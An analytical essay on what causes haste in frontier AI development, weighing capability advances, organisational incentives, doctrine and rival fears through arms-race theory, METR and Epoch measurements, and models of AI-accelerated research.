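# What drives haste in AI development: capability advances, organisations, doctrine and fear of rivals

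## What haste means and four explanations of it

Companies and states that build artificial intelligence (AI) often move faster, and check their systems less, than they say they would like to. Haste here means moving sooner, or with less checking, than a company or state would choose without a particular pressure. That pressure might be a competitor's launch, a funding deadline, an official belief that speed wins wars, or a technical result that makes something newly possible. A pressure is a driver of haste if removing it would reduce the haste, other things being equal.

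Fast progress is different from haste. A baker who buys a better oven gets bread out sooner without hurrying. But suppose he takes the loaves out after twenty minutes instead of thirty because the shop across the road opens at six. That is haste even if the bread turns out fine, because he would have waited if the other shop were closed. So a year of rapid gains in AI is not by itself evidence of haste, and a slow programme can still be hasty.

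Military aircraft programmes can be both slow and hasty. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) describes two cases. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision that the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 US servicemembers. Government investigators found that under "schedule pressures" the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline and did not mention a foreign competitor, which suggests that haste can arise without a rival.

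This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what an actor would have done without the pressure, though officials sometimes come close to stating it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, on why the armed forces must take up AI quickly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Hegseth is openly accepting less assurance for the sake of speed, and he names the pressure. An actor that would take the same risks without a rival, investor or deadline may be reckless, but it is not hasty in this sense.

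### How developers make a frontier model, and where they can hurry

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers build one in stages, and a pressure can affect one stage without affecting the others.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text, repeatedly, across a vast collection of writing and code. The network is in effect a formula with billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Engineers call the computing power "compute" and often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters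 times the number of text fragments, so 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments require about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring program or a second model grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks may be mathematics problems, programming jobs or long stretches of work with software tools. A developer can run new rounds of reinforcement learning on the same pretrained base and so release several stronger models without a new pretraining run.

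Testing covers what the model can do, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and whether users can bypass its safeguards through prompting. Some of this happens during training, but much of the formal testing happens near the end, when there is already pressure to meet a launch date. A bad result may mean going back a stage.

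Release is usually gradual. A company's staff often use a new model first, followed by selected customers and then the public. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back. Deployment and adoption follow release. Deployment means putting the model to work in a particular product or setting, and adoption means that an organisation builds its routines around it.

Companies control most of these steps. A company in a hurry can start a larger training run before it understands the last model, cut the testing period, or skip the limited release. Governments mostly push others to hurry. Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies, and that the White House then published an AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", that called for cutting "red tape". Armed forces hurry the adoption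 of AI, which has its own steps, from research and prototyping to testing and fielding.

The effect of a delay depends on when in development it happens. A company that holds back a release can still use the model internally, including for research towards the next one, whereas pausing reinforcement learning stops the model from improving and gives the company's testers time to catch up.

### Three models of arms competition and one addition

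Scholars of strategic studies have long debated why states arm when they do, a question close to that of what drives haste in AI development. *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (Buzan and Herring, 1998) surveys their answers, using "arms dynamic" to mean the whole set of factors that shape armed forces. It has one chapter on an action-reaction model, one on a domestic structure model and one on how the two relate.

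In the action-reaction model, a state builds weapons because another state has built them. The standard case is the naval race before the First World War, in which Britain built warships to keep its advantage and its European competitors built them to match or overtake Britain. Each side can see the other's ships but not its intentions, so a step one side takes for its own safety can look like a threat and prompt a response (the security dilemma). If the model is right, one side's effort should track the other's.

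The domestic structure model locates the cause inside the country, among the groups with a stake in arms programmes: military services that want equipment, firms that want contracts, research establishments that need the next project, and politicians with factories in their districts. These groups keep a programme moving when the rival has done nothing new, and may do so even after the rival has stopped. The V-22's funding deadline fits this model.

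A third explanation, the technological imperative, is often listed with these two. In this view, states and firms build something, even without a particular enemy, because technical progress has made it possible and because those who don't build it will be left with obsolete equipment. The idea comes from Buzan's 1987 textbook, *An Introduction to Strategic Studies*, which was reworked as *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998). Andrew Ross observed in a review that the 1998 book tries to avoid the "technological determinism" of the first. There is good reason to be wary of the idea, because someone has to decide to pay for the laboratories that produce inventions, and domestic budgets and foreign threats may explain that decision.

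Capability advances should still be considered as a separate explanation for haste in AI, because much of the progress comes from commercial research that no defence ministry ordered. A method that works also becomes available to every capable developer at about the same time, regardless of how they view one another.

Three of the four candidate drivers of haste in AI closely match these models. Advances in capability correspond to the technological imperative, beliefs about what rivals intend to action-reaction, and incentives inside companies and agencies to domestic structure. The fourth is doctrine, an official set of beliefs about how to compete or fight, which guides budgets, training and the acceptance of risk. Doctrine could be classed under domestic structure, since it comes from inside the state. But unlike budgets and career incentives, it settles in advance how a government will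 interpret a rival's move or a technical breakthrough, and how much testing the government will give up in response. It can also outlast the circumstances that produced it.

| Driver | Nearest model | Haste should rise when | Haste should fall when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability advances | Technological imperative | a new method works, whoever found it | technical progress stalls, even if rivals stay hostile |
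| Beliefs about rivals | Action-reaction | a rival launches, spends or threatens | the rival verifiably slows, or proves to be far behind |
| Incentives inside organisations | Domestic structure | a budget deadline, funding round or launch date comes near | owners or paymasters relax the deadline |
| Doctrine | None of its own | an official strategy ranks speed above checking | officials rewrite the strategy |

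### Three ways to tell the drivers apart

The most direct test of a driver is to remove it and see whether haste falls. If fear of China hurries American companies, they should lengthen their testing periods when they see good evidence that Chinese developers have fallen far behind. If the testing periods stay short, something else is keeping them short. But this test can miss a real driver when another one has the same effect. Even if fear of China had been hurrying American companies, competition with one another may keep them moving at the same pace after that fear is gone.

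Another test is whether haste follows a jump in capability or a move by a rival, but the two often happen together. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 settled whether the approach could scale, so competitors redirected their work towards something they now knew was achievable. As far as outsiders can tell, DeepSeek was responding both to a rival and to a technical fact. The four-month gap does not prove haste either, since DeepSeek may simply have been quick. The two causes are easier to separate when only one is present, such as when a rival government announces a large budget with no new capability behind it, or when a laboratory makes a breakthrough that its competitors do not yet know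 about.

It also helps to compare actors that share a technology but differ in organisation. If two companies train similar models on similar chips in the same year and one tests for twice as long, the technology cannot explain the difference. In an older example, Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submariners have had a much higher accident rate than American ones, and he credits the US Navy's rigorous procedures for the low American rate. This comparison is only suggestive, because accidents are an imperfect sign of haste and the submarines also differed.

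Actors' statements about their own motives are poor evidence in all three tests. A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to cite China, whether or not China affects its launch dates. Arbel and Tokson write that the race can be "a convenient alibi" for laboratories that give safety a low priority.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

The phrase "AI arms race" has been widely used since at least 2015, when AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would start one. Advocates of military spending also adopted the phrase. Its accuracy matters here because the usual definitions of an arms race include a claim about causes.

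Scharre, who directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says there is no AI arms race. He relies on a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace: "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The nations must also have roughly comparable power and closely interdependent defence policies, and the growth must come from military competition rather than unrelated domestic forces. Wallace took 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal growth in defence spending. In an arms race, growth passes 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about power and interdependence, but he finds that spending does not come close to meeting the definition. One outside estimate put American defence research and development on AI at $5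 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

The conclusion holds under that definition, but military AI could hardly have passed the test. To lift a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent on its own, AI spending would have had to rise from $5 billion to $75 billion in one year. The spending figure is also six years old, and it gives a level, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth. Because the definition counts only growth caused by the rivalry, anyone who applies it rules out the domestic structure model before looking at the evidence.

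Scharre still worries about haste without an arms race. He thinks the perception of a race could lead armed forces to cut testing and field unsafe systems even while their overall procurement moves slowly.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another think tank, makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that AI is a software tool, not a weapon, and that dozens of private firms build it for profit, so company revenue and market share measure success better than any military count. In his view, people usually talk of an arms race to demand money, attack incumbents or call for measures against risk. If he is right, the domestic structure model should explain most of the haste, with investors and customers in the place of generals. However, he concedes that China means to surpass the United States and that Washington feels it must respond, which is a case of action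 and reaction.

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, object to the other half of the phrase, the word "race". A race has a finish line, which in the space race was a flag on the Moon. Military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities, and they argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the competitor or permanently disable it. Leads can also be lost, and a developer that moves faster may speed up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used that design to overtake it. Competitors also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic, another American developer, has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

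Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the front-runners have stayed ahead for decades. But they argue that those leads depend on factories, capital and craft knowledge, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public access to the models and the hiring of researchers.

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, is a harder case for Arbel and Tokson. A developer whose models speed up its own research might compound a small lead into a permanent one, and the race would then have something very like a finish line. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits, and conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems entered the same cycle. But if two developers improve along the same exponential path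 six months apart, the lead stays at six months while the absolute gap in capability keeps widening. The disagreement is over whether such a gap would let the front-runner stop the other from ever catching up, and neither general experience with technology nor the record of AI so far settles it.

Even if leads are short, actors will not necessarily slow down. Short leads make winning less valuable, but they also discourage pausing, because a company four months ahead would lose its whole lead in a four-month pause. Even if racing is not worthwhile, people need only believe that it is to hurry, and the American government says it believes this. Its AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race.

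*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, keeps the term "arms race" but distinguishes three kinds. Latent arms races are contests over enabling resources such as semiconductors, computing power, industrial capacity and talent. Conventional ones concern military capabilities ready for use. In existential ones, governments frame the competition as necessary for the survival of the nation or the regime. The thesis places the US-China contest in all three categories, but mainly in the latent one. That would explain why a search of defence budgets turns up so little evidence of a race, since most spending on chips and data centres falls outside them.

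The thesis also links each type of race to a political outcome, using historical case studies as support. Latent races are the most closely associated with paths to war. Conventional races can end anywhere from escalation to stalemate. Existential races can create incentives to cooperate, which the thesis calls paradoxical. Three categories and a set of chosen cases are a weak basis for predicting war, and the scheme is more useful for distinguishing kinds of haste. A government in a latent race hurries construction and supply, and is tempted to skip checks on permits and power. The temptation to skip tests of the AI systems themselves is greater in a conventional race, where the goal is to field a system.

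The critics and the thesis agree that calling the competition a race helps to make it one. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* describes the label as a performative act, and Arbel and Tokson suggest that each country uses the race to justify its investment, which the other country then takes as proof that the race is real. They propose this mechanism but do not measure it. Scharre advises governments to stop announcing an AI arms race, because the announcement may encourage others to take shortcuts. How much that would achieve depends on what is causing the haste. A government can easily drop the word, and if belief in a race is what hurries people, tests should get longer. If the pressure comes from deadlines and investors, companies will keep the same launch dates and find another reason for them.

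## Capability advances as a cause of haste

Some of the pressure may come from the technology, however governments describe the competition. A new method can let developers build a product or weapon that nobody could build before, and every developer who sees it working may want it soon. When capability grows exponentially, the faster the growth, the further behind a delay of a given length leaves a developer. If AI models help to build their successors, a developer that gets ahead might use its better model to pull further ahead, which would make being first worth far more than in most industries.

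Researchers have measured the speed of progress much more closely than its effect on how long developers test their systems. The argument that capability advances cause haste therefore rests mostly on incentives and only a little on observed behaviour.

### New methods

Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, changed what developers could build. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI separately checked four measures of progress for a change of pace since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. The pattern that best fitted those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived,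 followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several other curves fit any single measure about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

A company that had planned to keep refining its older type of model would have fallen about 8 points further behind each year, on top of the initial jump. It had good reason to drop its plans and start again in a hurry. Google's response to ChatGPT two years earlier had a similar technical trigger, though commercial fear caused much of it.

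But developers do not sell everything that becomes possible. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes two products that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has no such blocks, and Anthropic chose to offer it only to organisations it has vetted, though it could have sold it to anyone. The company says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, which could mean that the filters have become more precise, or looser, or both.

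### The cost of a six-week delay

Calculating how much is lost through delay requires a measure of capability that grows at a roughly steady rate. The best known is task length, which METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes how METR timed human experts on 170 tasks that took from a few seconds to eight hours. METR then compared the results of 13 models built between 2019 and 2025. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-2 could do nothing that took a person more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months across the whole period, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months.

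If the horizon doubles every D days, a delay of t days divides the horizon a company's model has on a given date by 2^(t/D). For a six-week delay, this factor is 2^(42/207), or about 1.15, if the doubling time is 207 days (just under seven months), and about 1.27 if it is four months. A company that would have had a model with an eight-hour horizon would instead have one with a horizon of just under seven hours in the first case and about six hours and twenty minutes in the second.

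| Task length doubles every | Factor forgone by a six-week delay | Factor forgone by a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.15 | 1.84 |
| Four months | 1.27 | 2.83 |
| Three and a half months | 1.31 | 3.28 |

The company in this example stays six weeks behind its original schedule, and its proportional loss stays the same for as long as the doubling time does. The loss from a delay increases only when growth itself speeds up. The calculation also assumes that everyone else keeps going. If all developers waited the same six weeks, none would lose ground to another, and the delay would instead affect the people waiting for a better model. Most of the competitive disadvantage from delay therefore depends on rivals as well as on technology.

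Task length leaves out much of what a company would care about. Infobae notes that METR's tasks, though complex, are cleaner and more structured than much real work, which involves ambiguity and strategic decisions. *METR Time Horizons* adds that they are all coding tasks, on which laboratories concentrate their efforts. A model that fails half the time is also of limited use in many jobs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticises people for taking the trend as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, which the METR study does not show.

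The measure also doesn't capture how fast agents work or how many can work at once. Anthropic says that 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, while an earlier research version of Claude took 11 days. Nor does the horizon measure price, customers or safety record, so a 15 per cent longer horizon need not bring in 15 per cent more revenue.

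Six weeks of progress looks even smaller on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, it amounts to 1.6 points, while Epoch's 90 per cent confidence range for o1-mini is five points wide. A company that delayed a release by six weeks could lose its place at the top of a table over a difference too small for the table to measure reliably.

Faster progress also makes a delay more useful, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or mount cyberattacks, and safety researchers would have had little to study. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. One of his two reasons for slowing down is that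 AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. Faster progress means that a developer loses more by delaying, but it has also persuaded Amodei that the industry needs to slow down, so it doesn't push everyone towards haste. He has an interest here, since a coordinated slowdown would let the leading companies keep their lead, and he lists that among its advantages.

### AI that helps to build AI

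Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and the company writes that "we are not there yet". Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

The companies' own figures show heavy use of AI in research well short of that point. StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that AI, supervised by engineers, now writes over 90 per cent of the code the company needs. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found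 that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier.

It is hard to infer research progress from these numbers, because more code is not the same as more research and a 100-fold increase may start from almost nothing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from several economic models that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

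Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate their gains from AI. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from early 2026, put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a little later.

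A speed-up of this kind could fade or feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. In their model, better algorithms give a more capable model, the more capable model adds to research effort, and research effort gives better algorithms. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1 per cent. The condition is:

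(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

If the product is above 1, growth gets faster as algorithms improve. If it is below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. The product reaches 1 only if each extra index point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening.

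Cunningham and colleagues stress that their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The estimates of algorithmic progress they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold, for all stages of development combined. If tenfold is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. An estimate below threefold would raise the threshold, as would counting the recent surge in compute for coding agents, which the paper's figure for research effort leaves out. The companies hold most of the data that would settle the matter, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish it, starting with how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people and chips.

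Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. If a developer needs two kinds of algorithm and AI improves only one of them, progress will speed up and then stall until the other improves. Some gains are also limited, since code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can at most double in efficiency. Experiments need chips too, and by one estimate they took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the other 10 per cent going to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which models get rapidly better at easily checked work such as optimising code, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

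The best evidence so far came seven weeks later, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but cautioned that this figure was uncertain. If both figures are right, the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance.

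Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress increased by far less, so either they were exaggerating or something other than their own work, perhaps the wait for experiments to finish, was limiting progress. METR, however, found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's overall estimate is also less precise than its benchmark result. It estimates about twice the old pace, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, and the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.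 CNA adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, but it covers different models from METR's comparison, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding. Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past and counted three models the company had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

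The difference matters for Anthropic's own rules. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost at the threshold, and the confidence interval extends well to either side of it, although Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

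An earlier review had given reason to doubt Anthropic's own assessments. METR (2026) found that the company's February 2026 risk report counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR's result is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who asked whether the feedback could continue without new people or chips. Anthropic keeps adding both, so a loop with a product of 0.6 still speeds up its progress. Even feedback that depends on these additions is enough to cause haste, because a company improving at twice its old pace loses as many index points in a six-week delay as it used to lose in twelve weeks.

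### How long leads last

The public record up to mid-2026 does not show leads getting longer, as they should if the front-runner's advantage were compounding. The Decoder reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, who measured how long each model stayed at the top of the Epoch index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the leader changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 was an outlier, so comparing later leads with its lead exaggerates how much they have shortened. Recent leaders have also overtaken their predecessors by smaller margins.

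Seven weeks probably understates how long companies actually lead. The count is by model, so a model's time at the top also ends when its own developer releases a better one, as OpenAI did when it followed o3 with o3-pro. The count also leaves out unreleased models. The figure describes American developers overtaking one another, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI.

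If every week in the lead brings in the same revenue, a six-week launch delay costs a company the same amount of money whether its lead would have lasted seven weeks or a year. Short leads make each week seem more valuable because the delay takes up a larger share of the lead. A company that expects to lead for seven weeks before a rival's next launch loses 86 per cent of that time if it launches six weeks late. With a year-long lead like GPT-4's, it would lose 12 per cent.

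Short leads add pressure because they give a company fewer weeks to recover the cost of a training run from customers who insist on the best model. And if the company's delay is slightly longer than the lead it expected, it never has the best model.

A short lead can also be worth little. Customers who expect a different model to be best within two months have less reason to switch, and a company that misses one chance to lead can hope for another within the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, which offers some support for this view if his account is accurate. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the rest of the field, which would shorten the leader's advantage.

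Which argument is right depends on whether a lead of a few weeks brings any lasting advantage. Customers who stay and investors' money would both count, but the largest advantage would be a better model to use in the company's own research. That model would not by itself lengthen the lead, because a follower on the same path would stay seven weeks behind, but it would widen the gap in capability. With a seven-week lead, the front-runner's model can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as the follower's if task length doubles every four months, and about 1.75 times as long if it doubles every two. A front-runner that expected the doubling time to fall that far would have good reason to protect a lead that is hardly worth protecting today.

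### Missile accuracy and the technological imperative

All this assumes that developers take up what technology makes possible. The idea of a technological imperative turns that assumption into a general rule, and nuclear missile guidance looks like a good example. Ballistic missiles steer by inertial guidance, a gyroscope-based system that needs no radio signals or star sightings. During the Cold War, American and Soviet engineers made these systems accurate enough to threaten hardened military targets as well as cities. Each improvement can seem to lead naturally to the next.

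In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traces the history of missile accuracy through a succession of weapons. He argues that accuracy came out of the combined work of technologists, military services, laboratories and firms, and was shaped by strategic doctrines and by the way the services ran their tests. He rejects the idea that it was a natural or inevitable consequence of technological change, and the idea that rational states simply asked for better weapons. Greater accuracy was worth paying for only once somebody wanted to destroy silos and bunkers, because a missile doesn't need to be very accurate to hit a target as large as a city.

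MacKenzie goes further and asks whether there is anywhere "a sphere of the technical that is genuinely insulated from politics". In *Reading Response*, Loukissas (2006) interprets this as asking whether developers and users can rely on technical facts at all. MacKenzie's book became part of the "science wars" of the 1990s, which Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, describes as a dispute between scientific realists and social critics of science. The historical argument doesn't depend on which side was right, because the decision to spend twenty years improving a gyroscope isn't entirely objective even if the physics is.

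Some evidence on AI fits MacKenzie's account well. Models have improved quickly at coding, where the laboratories chose to concentrate. How much AI helps advance AI research depends on how companies budget their compute. OpenAI, for example, decided to devote a much larger share of its research compute to coding models. A company that used the same chips to serve customers would get less help with its research from the same technology.

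The best reply in defence of the technological imperative is that missiles, unlike AI, had very few buyers. If a country's armed forces didn't want a more accurate missile, nobody there would build one. Several AI companies can build whatever a new method allows, and they sell to millions of customers, so if one company holds back, another may build the system anyway.

The spread of reasoning models supports this reply. DeepSeek released one four months after OpenAI, and by the end of March 2025 a reasoning model from Google DeepMind topped Epoch's index. If organisations chose the direction of technology as freely as MacKenzie's history suggests, three such different organisations in two rival countries should not all have arrived at the same method within about six months.

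Developers may have converged because they were watching one another, in which case the cause would be rivalry. The reply works only if other developers are ready to take up what one leaves alone, so it implies that technical progress drives haste largely through competitors. OpenAI's history offers a test. It had the best model by Epoch's measure for about a year and has rarely held that position for long since, but capability advanced in both periods. If OpenAI tested its models as briefly in GPT-4's year as it did later, the technology may be enough to explain the haste. If testing became shorter only after others had caught up, the pressure came from competitors.

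## Fear of what a rival intends

A rival can make a company or government hurry only through what people there believe about the rival. They can usually see what it has released, but not what it is training, how close it is to a breakthrough, or what it would do with a large lead. If they assume the worst, they may hurry to keep up with a rival that is doing nothing unusual. Their haste then gives the rival a reason to hurry too.

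### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how steps states take for their own safety can lead them to arm against one another even when all of them want peace. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a country that builds a navy to protect its trade can use the same ships to cut off another country's. Before the First World War, Britain saw the new German fleet as a threat, and Jervis thinks it was right. But the British often overlooked that their own fleet, whatever its purpose, could seize German colonies and trade in any dispute.

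According to Jervis, the strongest pressure comes from the harm a state would suffer if it held back and the other side did not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly because an aggressor would have to show its intentions long before it could threaten an island. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait. American officials disagreed in a similar way over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain". People who fully agree about a rival's intentions can still disagree about haste because they differ over how much harm coming second would do.

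Planners can also talk themselves into a race by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building without considering that neither might build.

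Two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival responds with a still smaller one, and the competition settles down. When offence has the advantage, wars are short and the first blow may decide them, so a state cannot wait for clear evidence that its rival is building new weapons.

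The other condition is whether states can tell each other's offensive preparations from defensive ones. If states can protect themselves with things like fortresses, which can't be used to invade, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive weapons. Jervis combines the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
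|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can afford to react slowly |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression may pay, but others get a warning | Peaceful states are secure and have no reason to race |

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s persuaded Europe's governments that attack had the advantage, and by 1914 their plans depended on moving first. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest of his four worlds in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the technology they already had.

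A technology that gives attackers a moderate advantage could do more harm than one that gives them a large advantage. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Both states do best when defence has a strong advantage. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because they then need expensive forces to deter an attack, and the wars that do happen are larger, longer and more destructive.

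### Offence and defence in AI

Whether AI favours attackers is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect the main worries. AI might help someone design new biological weapons. It might also undermine nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Nobody can yet test these claims, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

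How much a competitor would lose by coming second is a better guide to its haste than the balance on a battlefield. If a follower can easily copy or steal the leader's work, it can wait, much as nineteenth-century Britain could. If the leader could use a short head start to disable all rival programmes, waiting would be very dangerous. The short leads and easy copying described earlier suggest the first situation, while the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself suggests the second.

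Jervis's other condition is easier to judge, because offensive and defensive AI look much the same. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or an attacker exploit them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards, so even a foreign government that knew everything about the model itself would not know how its owner meant to use it. The same chips can also serve a chatbot one month and train a military system the next.

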